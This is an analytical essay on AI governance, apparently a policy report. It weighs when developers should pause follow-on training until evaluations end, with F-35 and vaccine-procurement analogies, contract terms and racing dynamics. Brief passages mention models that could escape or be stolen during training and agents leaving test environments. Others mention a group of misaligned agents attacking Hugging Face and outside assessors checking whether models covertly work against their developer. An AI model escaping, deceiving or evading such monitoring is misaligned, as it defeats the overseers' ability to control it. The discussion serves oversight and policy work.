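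They find that a developer will test on more people than is best for society, because it bears only part of the harm to others and, they assume, is more optimistic about the risks. Suppose α is 0.5, κ is the whole population, and the value of the information relative to the harm of testing one more person is 1 for the developer but 0.2 for society. By their formula, the developer would then test the model on 25% of the population, when 1% would be best for society. At lower levels of risk, the developer may release the model to everyone without a trial, even though a small test would still be best for society.

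They propose that a regulator first decide whether a model needs a trial, then use the results to decide whether the developer may release it more widely. They argue that taxes on harm would work less well because the regulator can't observe how optimistic the developer is. The first version of their paper, from 2023, recommended required trials combined with liability for harm.

The three models differ in whether learning requires use, whether anyone can reverse that use, and how much a small trial can reveal. None of them includes criminals who wait for a wider release before they attack, and this omission matters for the most capable AI models. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as an example of the limited trial they have in mind, but its members were defenders, so it could reveal little about what criminals would do with the AI model.

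Acemoglu and Lensman concede that early adoption might help people learn and that this could justify experiments in a few industries. A small trial that the developer can stop is therefore consistent with all three models, but a release to everyone needs much stronger assumptions. Learning from use about an irreversible harm, such as helping a criminal make a biological weapon, would mean letting it happen first.

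Gans's case for speed also applies to releasing the lead model, not to starting the next training run. The developer can learn from customers' use of the lead model without starting that run. If use is the best way to find faults, that is even a reason to delay the run, so that the developer can correct them before training a successor.

### When users won't give up a model

The case for learning from use is much weaker if the developer can't withdraw the model afterwards. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, including some who had come to treat GPT-4o as a companion. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers, and it stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026.

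OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o shows that a company can have full technical control over a model and still find it hard to withdraw. OpenAI removed the model to simplify its product, so the case doesn't show how users would react to a serious safety warning. In April 2025, OpenAI had reversed an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. That was much easier, probably because people had used the new version for only a few days and got the previous one back.

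Organisations become dependent too. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to stop using language models even if it became clear that the models harmed learning. Withdrawal may be hardest in the industries where it would prevent the most harm.

A developer can account for this dependence in the break-even rule by adding the cost of withdrawal to L. Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing the model would cost each of 10,000 buyers $1,000 after a month of use and $40,000 after a year. L then rises from $300 million to $310 million after a month, or to $700 million after a year. The break-even probability falls from 18% to 13%, so a fault that takes a year to appear justifies more initial caution than one that appears within weeks.

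The developer can limit how much customers depend on a new model during a pilot by setting an end date, keeping the previous model available and asking customers to build systems that can switch between models. It can also switch the new model off for a day, with notice, to see which customers can keep working. Those that can't should have a working replacement before the developer lets them use the new model for anything important.

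## Contracts and milestones that keep the choice open

An end date on a pilot stops customers from depending on a new model too early. A developer's contracts with chip suppliers and investors need similar limits, because its losses after a bad evaluation result depend largely on the payments it has already promised. Most AI contracts are private, but governments have often ordered weapons and vaccines before testing ended, and public auditors have recorded what happened.

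### The F-35 fighter

Lockheed Martin began building the F-35, an American fighter aircraft for the US forces and foreign buyers, in 2007. According to *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the programme reached full-rate production only in March 2024, 17 years later. A weapon reaches that stage once it has shown acceptable performance and reliability.

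Whenever a test found a fault, such as cracks in the bulkheads during ground tests, the aircraft that Lockheed had already built needed repairs. The table combines estimates of these retrofit costs from GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2012), *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2013) and, for 2017, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter*.

| Date of estimate | Aircraft | Retrofit cost |
|---|---|---|
| June 2012 | First four annual orders | At least $373 million |
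| March 2013 | First four annual orders | About $900 million |
| March 2013 | Next six annual orders (forecast) | About $827 million |
| April 2017 | All 285 bought so far | $1.77 billion |

The estimated repair cost for the first four orders more than doubled in nine months, to $15.5 million for each American aircraft. This was about 7% of the cost of those orders, and the cost per aircraft was falling. The total in 2017 was close to the sum of the two 2013 figures, so by then the programme could predict its repair costs fairly well.

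Building early also slowed the tests. In 2017 the Pentagon needed 23 aircraft for operational testing, which checks whether a weapon works under realistic conditions. Many of the 23 came from early production, and together they needed 155 retrofits before the tests could begin. GAO estimated that a 12-month delay in the earlier development tests could add more than $1.7 billion to the cost of finishing development, almost as much as all the retrofits had cost so far. An AI developer could likewise slow its tests by giving a follow-on run the staff and chips that the lead model's testers need.

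The Pentagon limited the cost of retrofits by ordering fewer aircraft. It had planned to buy 1,591 by 2017, but by 2012 it had cut that to 365. At the 2017 average of $6.2 million per aircraft, retrofitting 1,591 would have cost almost $10 billion.

American law was also supposed to limit the overlap between testing and production. A programme can't go beyond low-rate production until operational testing is complete and the Pentagon's testing office has reported to Congress. But Defense One (2022) reports that "low-rate" came to mean up to 152 aircraft a year for the F-35. FLYING's *Snowballing Delays In F-35 Development Lead To Increased DOD Risk, GAO Says* quotes GAO's warning that the Pentagon would have bought a third of all its F-35s before deciding whether they were ready for full-rate production. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2018) reports that the Pentagon also planned to leave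 some critical faults unresolved until after that decision. A contract that makes the main part of a training run wait for an evaluation therefore needs a firm limit on the computing power the developer can use beforehand. It should also list the faults the developer must fix first.

The closest parallel to a follow-on run is Block 4, a package of F-35 upgrades that builds on earlier software called Block 3F. In 2017 the Pentagon planned to ask for proposals for the first part of Block 4 nearly a year before GAO expected development testing of Block 3F to end. GAO warned that new faults in Block 3F might force the Pentagon to reconsider what it wanted from Block 4. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) describes years of rising costs and delays in Block 4. The early start may not have caused these problems, but it doesn't seem to have saved much time.

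### Why partner countries found it hard to slow down

Partner countries in the F-35 program pay the same basic price per aircraft as the United States in each annual order, so larger orders lower the price for everyone. When the United States cut its orders to avoid retrofits, the price rose for its partners. AIN's *Lockheed F-35 Partners Won't Suffer Unduly Production Slowdown* (2012) reports that six of the eight partners had already committed to or ordered aircraft. A Lockheed director still expected the price to keep falling as production became more efficient.

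When a partner country cuts its F-35 order, the price can rise for the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress let the Pentagon buy more F-35s than planned if this needed no extra money and would offset the effects of these cuts. This helped protect the price, but any extra aircraft bought before testing ended might also need repairs. In Defense News' *GAO urges caution on economic order quantity buy for F-35 jet* (2017), Lockheed's chief executive argued that larger orders would reduce costs throughout the supply chain. She was probably right about production costs, but buyers also had to consider the cost of repairs.

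Most partners avoided the worst of the repairs by taking their aircraft later. Only five of the 63 aircraft in the first four orders were for partners. In January 2017, partners and other foreign buyers accounted for 60 of the 142 aircraft in production. But waiting caused other problems. GAO found in 2012 that the programme's changing prospects made it hard for partners to plan their budgets and bases or decide when to retire older aircraft.

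AI developers could face the same pressure if several of them order chips together for a discount. If one pauses for safety reasons and this raises the price for the others, the others will all want it to continue. The contract should fix each company's price even if another company reduces its order.

### Does overlap usually raise costs?

The F-35 is one programme, and an unusually large one. Glass (1988), in *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, compared 14 American weapons from the 1970s. He measured overlap as the share of the initial operational testing period that was still to come when the Pentagon approved production. If testing starts at time t₁ and ends at t₂, and the Pentagon approves production at time m, the overlap is

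C = 100 × (t₂ − m) / (t₂ − t₁)

If tests last 12 months and approval comes after four, for example, the overlap is 67%.

| Overlap | Programmes | Average unit cost, as a share of the planned cost | Average delay, as a share of the planned time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (66% or more) | 4 | 288% | 50% |
| Medium (33% to 66%) | 5 | 233% | 71% |
| Low (below 33%) | 5 | 193% | 59% |

Costs rose more in programmes with more overlap, but the link was weak. Overlap accounted for about 14% of the variation in cost growth (a correlation of 0.38) and almost none of the variation in delays. The CH-53 helicopter had no overlap and still took more than twice as long as planned. The Pershing I missile, which was not among the 14 programmes, met its most important goals without large cost increases, although the Pentagon approved production more than two years before field testing began.

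With only 14 programmes, however, the study can't rule out a strong link. Its correlation of 0.38 is consistent with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.8. The sample also includes only weapons that the military went on to use, which makes overlap look safer than it is by leaving out failures such as the DIVAD anti-aircraft gun. The Army began buying DIVAD long before testing ended and cancelled it in 1985 after purchasing 146.

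Birchler, Groo and Christle (2009), in *Design Build Concurrency*, measured the overlap between development and production by the share of development money that Congress authorised in the same years as production money. They found no consistent link between overlap and cost growth, and in one comparison the programmes with little planned overlap did worse. One reason may be that such measures ignore which part of a weapon is unfinished. A shipyard can safely build a mast while engineers are still designing parts for the engine room, but not before they have settled which antennas the mast will carry.

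An AI developer's contract for a purchase should be conditional on the evaluation result if the purchase's value depends on that result. For example, a large set of training problems written by the lead model may be worthless if the model turns out to be dishonest, so the contract for them should be conditional. Most of the contract for a data centre does not need to be, because the data centre will be useful whatever the tests find.

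### Paying for vaccines before the trials ended

In May 2020 the US government started Operation Warp Speed to accelerate Covid-19 vaccine development. It aimed for 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. A new vaccine typically takes ten years or longer to develop, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2020). Companies usually finish one stage before paying for the next, partly because each stage is expensive and shows whether the next is likely to succeed. Under Warp Speed, companies began large-scale manufacturing during the clinical trials, and in some cases the government took on the financial risk. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) reports that the government had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020.

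The government spread this money over six vaccines that used three different technologies, so that one failure would not ruin the whole programme. Using different technologies was important because vaccines that shared one could fail together. If each vaccine had a 40% chance of success (an invented figure) and the chances were independent, the probability that at least one of the six would succeed would be 1 − 0.6⁶, or 95%. If the two vaccines using each technology always succeeded or failed together, the probability would fall to 1 − 0.6³, or 78%.

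Some purchases also depended on the result. In July 2020 the government agreed to pay Pfizer and BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised or approved the vaccine and the companies had delivered it. If the vaccine had failed, the companies would have paid for making it. Government contracts differed on who would pay if a vaccine failed.

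Two COVID-19 vaccines received emergency authorisation in December 2020, less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus. The companies still collected early safety data from small groups before starting large trials, and the public received no doses before authorisation. Stanley (2022), in *New GAO Report HHS Faces Outstanding Issues as It Assumes Vaccine Responsibilities*, notes that GAO counted flexible contracts and early investment in several vaccines among the successes.

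Paying early for Covid-19 vaccines didn't guarantee supply. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what those with authorised vaccines had agreed to provide by the end of March. Factories had too little capacity and too few trained staff, and one factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that used to arrive within a week.

### What is different about a training run

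A flawed model can do harm during training, before anyone deletes it, whereas a manufacturer can destroy the doses of a vaccine that fails its trial before they hurt anyone. In 2021 contamination at a factory in Baltimore spoiled millions of doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Discarding them wasted a lot of money, but they hurt nobody while they were in storage.

Spreading the risk also works differently for AI models than for vaccines. Each additional vaccine in a warehouse cost the government money but added no danger to the public. If a developer starts three follow-on runs in case two of them fail, it has three models that might escape or be stolen. The runs are also likely to share data and training methods, so one fault could spoil them all.

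The vaccine programme is therefore a good argument for preparing the factory early, which for an AI developer means chips, power and secure buildings, but it doesn't justify starting the training run early. If its contracts allow, a developer can reserve the capacity during the evaluation and decide about the run later.

### How a contract can leave room for a bad result

Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays for a minimum amount of capacity whether or not it uses it. If the developer reserves a quantity Q at price c and has to pay for at least a share m of it, then using an amount u costs

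c × max(u, mQ)

Suppose a developer reserves data centre capacity that costs $500 million in full, and must pay for at least 80% of it. The developer owes $400 million even if it uses none. The supplier wants this guarantee because it may have borrowed money to build the data centre. In return, the developer usually gets a lower price or capacity it could not otherwise secure.

An option gives the developer the right, for a fee, to take the capacity later at an agreed price. If the developer decides not to use the capacity, it loses only the fee. If the developer would waste an amount W with probability p without the option, the option is worth a fee of up to pW. For example, with a 20% chance of wasting $300 million, the option is worth up to $60 million.

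The F-35 programme also moved towards options. In 2016 the Pentagon was considering a block buy, a single contract for several years of aircraft, which GAO said could limit Congress's control over spending. By 2017 it planned one annual contract instead, with separate options for each of the next two years. It still wanted to spend more than $650 million buying two years' worth of parts in advance to get a lower price, but GAO doubted that the savings were certain enough. An AI developer could commit to one year of computing capacity and buy options on the next two.

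An option is useful only if it lasts until the evaluation ends. OpenAI took 25 days to confirm that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, so a three-week option would have forced it to decide before it had the result. The developer should be able to extend the option for a fixed fee if the testers need more time.

Paying in instalments, or tranches, helps a developer that is waiting for test results only if the later instalments depend on those results. If they fall due in March, June and September regardless, the developer has to pay them even if it has stopped the run. Lawyers use the term "condition precedent" for an event that must happen before a duty arises. The Pfizer agreement had one, since the government owed nothing until the FDA had acted.

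### What large AI deals pay for

Some of the largest AI deals have conditions, but the published conditions mostly concern the amount of hardware in use. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to install six gigawatts of AMD's chips over several years. In return AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI gains this right in tranches, the first when it installs one gigawatt and the others as its purchases grow to six. AMD's share price also has to reach set levels, rising to $600 for the last tranche, and OpenAI has to meet the technical and commercial milestones needed for such a large installation.

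In September 2025 Nvidia announced a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, one stage for each of the ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems OpenAI installed. When OpenAI announced a new funding round in February 2026, Nvidia's share was $30 billion. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in the same round, $15 billion at first and $35 billion once certain conditions were met.

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. In the same agreement, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion.

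The companies announced these terms when they made the deals and may have changed them since. None of the milestones they described depends on the result of a safety evaluation. But the announcements are summaries, and Amazon's did not specify all its conditions, so they can't show whether the full contracts let a developer delay a payment or an installation for safety reasons.

A milestone based on installed chips doesn't directly reward a developer for starting a training run early, because the developer can use the chips to serve customers instead. But it does make falling behind on installation expensive. OpenAI's full warrant would be worth about $96 billion if AMD's shares reached $600. A pause of a few weeks would put little of that at risk, but a long one could reduce the revenue OpenAI needs to pay for the next gigawatt.

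If an investor owed the developer $5 billion once its model passed a safety test, the developer would have a strong reason to choose an easy test or stop looking for faults. It would be better for the investor to pay when an outside assessor confirms that the evaluation is complete, whatever the result. The developer would still want to finish quickly, so the contract should specify which tests the evaluation must include.

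### Terms a developer could ask for

The table gives terms that would make it cheaper to act on a bad result. The numbers are illustrative.

| Term | What the developer could do | What the other side might want |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible use | Switch the capacity to safety work or customer service, or resell it | Approval of any new user |
| Payment after a gate | Owe the second instalment only once the run has passed its gate | A fee, and a date after which it can sell the capacity to someone else |
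| Safety suspension | Stop for up to 60 days a year without penalty | Evidence from an outside assessor, and the right to rent out the chips meanwhile |
| Substitute model | Move customers to a named older model | A lower price, and the right to leave after 30 days |
| No early launch date | Announce a date only after the evaluation ends | Enough notice to prepare |

The developer needs both the legal right to switch and the practical ability to do so. Safety researchers may need isolated machines, which could take the supplier weeks to set up, so the developer should agree on the arrangement in advance. It should also consider an option on extra capacity, in case the evaluation shows that the next run needs more monitoring.

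The holds of 2026 suggest how long a suspension right should last. OpenAI's two pauses totaled about 25 days, and Anthropic postponed its pretraining by at least six weeks. A limit of 30 days a year would have covered only OpenAI. Sixty days would have covered both, but a supplier with loans to repay can't easily go two months without income. The developer could offer to extend the contract by the length of the suspension, so that the supplier is still paid in full, but later.

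The supplier will also worry that a developer short of money might invent a safety problem to get out of the contract. The contract should therefore name the events that allow a suspension, such as a model reaching a new danger threshold or an agent leaving its test environment. The developer should be able to stop at once and provide the evidence afterwards. If the assessor finds no good reason for the suspension, the developer pays for the lost time. Without these terms, the developer would either have to wait for permission while a dangerous run continued or be free to leave any contract it regretted.

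Both sides should also agree in advance how to share the cost. The Pentagon and Lockheed did not settle this early enough, and a dispute over who would pay for further retrofits delayed the F-35's fifth annual order. They agreed to split the cost of known changes equally. If tests revealed new faults, they would renegotiate the contract's target cost, but Lockheed would earn no profit on the extra work. An AI developer and its supplier could split the cost of a suspension in the same way, and the supplier should not profit from it, for example by charging a high fee to restart the machines.

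A contract with customers should promise a standard of service rather than access to a particular model. The developer can then withdraw a faulty model without breaking the contract, as long as the substitute meets the standard. Keeping a substitute ready costs money. The US forces were spending about $8 billion in 2013 to extend the lives of older aircraft and buy new ones because the F-35 was late. An AI developer has to reserve enough chips to run the older model for all its customers and keep testing that their systems still work with it.

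Some customers need a release date so that they can train staff or close an older service. The developer can promise them 60 days' notice once the evaluation is finished. Waiting delays revenue, so the developer may be tempted to offer a discount to customers who sign early. If it does, the contract should let either side cancel without penalty after a bad result.

### An invented contract with and without these terms

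Suppose a developer is considering a contract for computing power for a follow-on run. The lead model's evaluation will take four more weeks, and signing now and starting the run at once would save $200 million in delay costs. Under the ordinary contract, the developer owes $500 million whatever happens. It can't resell the capacity and has no other use for it. The developer would also owe customers $60 million if it missed the launch date it has promised them.

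Under the flexible contract, the developer pays $200 million for the first part of the capacity and owes the other $300 million only after the evaluation ends and the run passes its gate. If the result is bad, the developer can recover $120 million by switching or reselling the capacity it has paid for. It has promised no launch date but spends $10 million on a substitute model if the new one is late. The table shows L, the money the developer would lose after a bad result.

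| After a bad result | Ordinary contract | Flexible contract |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for capacity | $500 million | $200 million |
| Recovered from other uses | 0 | −$120 million |
| Penalties to customers | $60 million | 0 |
| Substitute model | 0 | $10 million |
| Wasted staff time and electricity | $40 million | $40 million |
| **L** | **$600 million** | **$130 million** |

If the run would harm nobody, the break-even probability for the ordinary contract is 200 / (200 + 600), or 25%. The flexible contract costs the developer an extra $20 million whether the result is good or bad. With this fee subtracted from the benefit of signing early, the break-even probability for the flexible contract is (200 − 20) / (200 + 130), or about 55%.

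If the chance of a bad result is 30%, signing the ordinary contract now is on average $40 million worse than waiting, while signing the flexible one is $81 million better. The flexible terms are worth their $20 million fee only when the chance of a bad result is above 20/470, or about 4%.

These terms make much less difference if an early run could harm other people. With $1.5 billion of expected harm after a bad result, the break-even probability rises only from 8.7% under the ordinary contract to 9.8% under the flexible one. The flexible contract saves the developer money but does not make the model safer. In this case the developer should use it to reserve the capacity and wait for the evaluation before starting the run.

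The developer should do this calculation before it signs. Once it has signed the ordinary contract and promised customers a date, it owes the $500 million even if it never starts the run, and a bad result will probably make it miss the date anyway. Starting early then risks only the $40 million of staff time and electricity, so the break-even probability of a bad result rises from 25% to 200/240, or 83%. A developer that looks only at its own money now has a reason to start even if it expects the evaluation to go badly, although the run is no safer than before.

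## What makes developers stop waiting, and who can check

An expensive chip contract or a competitor's imminent launch gives a developer a reason to start its next training run, even if it expects bad results from the evaluation. Companies rarely announce that they have stopped waiting. More often, they make several smaller decisions that each seem reasonable, and outsiders can learn to recognise the signs of these decisions.

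### How a plan to wait fails

The easiest sign to spot is a launch date that the developer set before the evaluation ended. Once sales staff have told customers to expect a model in October, everyone in the company knows which evaluation result would be convenient. A date alone proves little, since OpenAI planned an October launch for GPT-6.1 Astra and still cancelled it. Tests that are unfinished on launch day are more worrying, as is a company that never changes its launch dates, whatever its testers find.

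A developer can also run every planned test but spend less time on each. Suppose it planned to run 100,000 test tasks but stopped after 25,000 to meet a deadline. If it saw no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 12 in 100,000 instead of 3 in 100,000. A summary reporting "no failures found" would look the same in both cases, so a reader has to compare the number of tasks and days with the original plan. Most outside tests with published lengths were already much shorter than the EU's code of practice recommends.

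Developers sometimes change the threshold after seeing the result. They may have a good reason, because tests do turn out to be faulty. But a company that can choose among several reasonable versions of a test will probably find one that its model passes. If each version has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of five versions clears it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A developer that wants a new threshold should keep the old one for the current model and apply the new one to the next, unless an outside assessor agrees that the old test was faulty.

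Money already spent can also push a developer to continue. A manager who argues that the company can't stop because it has put $300 million into the run is wrong, because that money is spent either way. A decision memo that gives past spending as a reason to continue is a sign of this mistake.

A follow-on run under another name is the hardest failure to detect. A developer that has promised to put a ten-week run on hold could instead run ten one-week "experiments", each starting from the previous one's checkpoint. Small runs during a hold can be legitimate, and OpenAI used some in August 2026 to test its safeguards. To tell the difference, a reviewer has to add up the computing power used along each chain of checkpoints and find out whether the final checkpoint became a product.

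Anthropic's rule of waiting 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones has a similar weakness. The rule exempts safety, security and alignment work, and Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides what qualifies. A researcher using the model to make training easier to monitor may write much the same code as one using it to make training faster.

### Why a close rival makes waiting harder

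Suppose two companies each have a model under evaluation and put the chance of a bad result at 20%. (The numbers here are invented.) Waiting costs a company $50 million if its result is good. A company that starts early and gets a good result takes $150 million of business from a rival that is late. A company that starts early and gets a bad result loses $450 million, including the harm it would have to pay for. The table shows the average outcome for one of the companies, in millions of dollars.

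| | Rival waits | Rival starts early |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | −40 | −160 |
| Company starts early | +30 | −90 |

Starting early leaves the company $70 million better off than waiting, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both start early, and each ends up $50 million worse off than if both had waited. The public is worse off too, because it bears harm that neither company would pay for and that the table leaves out.

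The two companies could agree to wait, but either would still gain $70 million by secretly breaking the agreement. To deter this, the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught must exceed $70 million. If outsiders would catch half of all breaches, the penalty must be more than $140 million, and if they would catch only one in ten, it must be more than $700 million. Better checks allow a smaller penalty, but a penalty of any size would fail if nobody could detect a breach.

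### Promises that depend on what rivals do

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop developing more capable models if its safeguards fell behind, and gave competition as its reason. It argued that if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued, the world could become less safe. Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

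The argument is strongest when a careless rival would soon build an equally capable model anyway. It is weaker for a company in the lead, because followers learn from its models. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be about twice as far behind without American models to learn from, which suggests that a leader that stops also slows some of the companies behind it. Amodei believes that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over how other companies behave, but he concedes that it also speeds up the whole field.

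In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about rivals to its *Preparedness Framework*. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of risk. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share evidence that they are stronger.

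These conditions make the clause much narrower than a general permission to match competitors. The reasoning behind it makes some sense for misuse, because if criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing. But it doesn't apply to a model that might escape during training, because a second escape would do further damage no matter how careless the first company had been.

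Critics reply that such clauses make the promise meaningless, because they let a company stop waiting when a rival is moving fast, which is when the commitment is most needed. If every developer has a similar clause, the least careful one lowers the standard for all the others, even if each of them stays slightly more careful than that one. In June 2026 Tech Trenches made a related complaint about an Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did the same. The blogger predicted that Anthropic would never have to keep it, because at least one rival would always refuse.

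The holds later that year are partial evidence against the critics. OpenAI stopped training in September without knowing what standards its rivals followed, and Anthropic postponed its pretraining although its closest American competitors were only months behind. Both companies were more careful than their clauses about rivals required. But each chose a delay of weeks, and neither had to withhold a finished, profitable model for half a year while a competitor sold a similar one. Anthropic came closest when it held back Mythos for about four months. The companies have shown that they will accept a moderate loss without their rivals doing the same, but not that they would accept a very large one.

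### Proposals for a common pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) proposed a way for each company to lose less by waiting. He said he wrote it because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of badly aligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could seize control of computers across the whole internet.

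Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that training would continue, but companies would have enough time to align and protect their models, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or sabotage. He argues that an extra year or two of alignment work now could greatly reduce the danger.

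His plan has three steps:

- Outside evaluators work inside each company, with access like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second is harder because some useful forms of coordination between competitors raise legal problems and would need government support.

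In his second essay, from November, Amodei proposed legislation, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models. Regulators could block a training run as well as a release. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. Government agencies could extend the wait, and would set capability thresholds that a company could pass only if its safety had improved to match. Amodei did not specify the thresholds.

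On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up Pachocki's idea of capability limits that a developer may pass only with sufficient safeguards. In OpenAI's version, the limits rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable.

The two proposals differ mainly in who sets the rules. Amodei wants a law, while Altman and Brockman describe standards that developers agree on among themselves. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI's proposal gives governments no specific role. The proposal also doesn't say where the first limit lies, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen if one didn't.

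A new industry body might fill part of the gap. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report by The Information that the three companies hope to launch it by early 2027. They modeled it on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. Nobody has said how it would enforce its standards.

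The companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight. According to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House drafted an order for one but dropped it after the heads of Meta and Nvidia objected in public. It then told the three companies to agree among themselves before the government did anything more. The new authority would also define how companies should carry out their voluntary safety promises, which could make it much easier to judge whether a company has kept a promise to pause. But the planners don't expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or most developers of open models, so some of the rivals that make it harder to wait would not be assessed at first.

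Some critics doubt the companies' motives. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute accepts that many people at the leading companies sincerely fear AI, but in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* he notes that these companies also face cheaper open-weight competitors. Strict rules could protect the leading companies' market as well as the public. This conflict of interest is a good reason not to let the companies write the rules alone, but it doesn't make a delay less useful if the danger is real.

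Others think the proposals are far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where a driver should stop rather than slow down. He calculates that even if the most dangerous stage is still six generations of models away, which he considers optimistic, Anthropic's 14-day waits would add only 84 days. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei's main objection to stopping is that authoritarian states might get there first. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone, since his answer would show how much his position depends on rivals.

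### Mandatory tests and the White House

OpenAI has asked for laws too. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called in September for mandatory national safety requirements and shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He wanted the rules to apply only to the few well-funded companies that build the most capable systems. OpenAI also endorsed California bills on independent safety assessors and on auditors of AI systems.

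A law can require tests and still leave the government little power to make a company wait. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft that Anthropic shared with members of Congress. Registered outside evaluators would review each developer regularly and would have 72 hours to report any imminent danger of the kinds the bill lists. The government could block a model's release or use only if the Commerce Department persuaded a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

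That standard suits an emergency better than an unfinished evaluation. When testers can't tell whether a model is dangerous, a good gate delays the next training run, but a government lawyer would have little evidence to show a judge. The draft would also override some state laws. In his November essay, Amodei asks for much more, including power over training runs and freedom for the states to go further.

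Congress has not passed such a law. Tam writes in *United States* that bills from members of both parties would require independent audits, tests before release and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but that the administration has largely preferred voluntary safeguards. The Associated Press reported in September that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. A developer that waits can therefore expect little help from the federal government in making its rivals wait.

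The administration did sign a voluntary accord with leading developers that month. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* explains that each company promises to set up strong internal controls, give a team the power to carry them out, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the work. The Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that breaks these public promises. But each company chooses its own auditor, and an auditor that wants next year's contract may hesitate to report that the client ignored its own gate. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls.

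Other governments are moving towards outside tests. Australia announced in November that it would legislate for independent evaluation of frontier models, with a regulator and significant penalties. It has not yet set the thresholds or a starting date, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed the Paris call for AI safety and security, a declaration in which the companies agreed to some independent testing and to shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* adds that the United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed and that nobody has explained how to enforce it.

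### What outside assessors can see

An outsider can check whether a company has released a model to the public by trying to use it. Checking whether the company has paused training is much harder and requires seeing its internal records, because a cluster that has stopped one run may be running another.

METR and Redwood Research had access to OpenAI during a pilot in July and August 2026. The weaknesses they found show that the access was useful, but they had not confirmed OpenAI's repairs when they reported. Assessors who leave before the repairs are finished can't judge whether a hold should end, even if they can explain why it was necessary.

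In September, Altman promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access, as Anthropic had. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table is based on the terms that thezvi quotes.

| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI can remove confidential evidence from its reports |
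| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to help monitor and correct training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo is sending six people for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. METR can sample checkpoints from the run, records of the model's actions and alerts from OpenAI's monitors. It can set its own priorities within the agreed scope. This is far more than outside testers usually get in the days before a launch, and METR may find failures that OpenAI's tools missed.

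Apollo faces stricter limits on publishing what employees tell it than on publishing what it finds in the data. OpenAI can't remove a finding from Apollo's reports merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction weakens its conclusions. But Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

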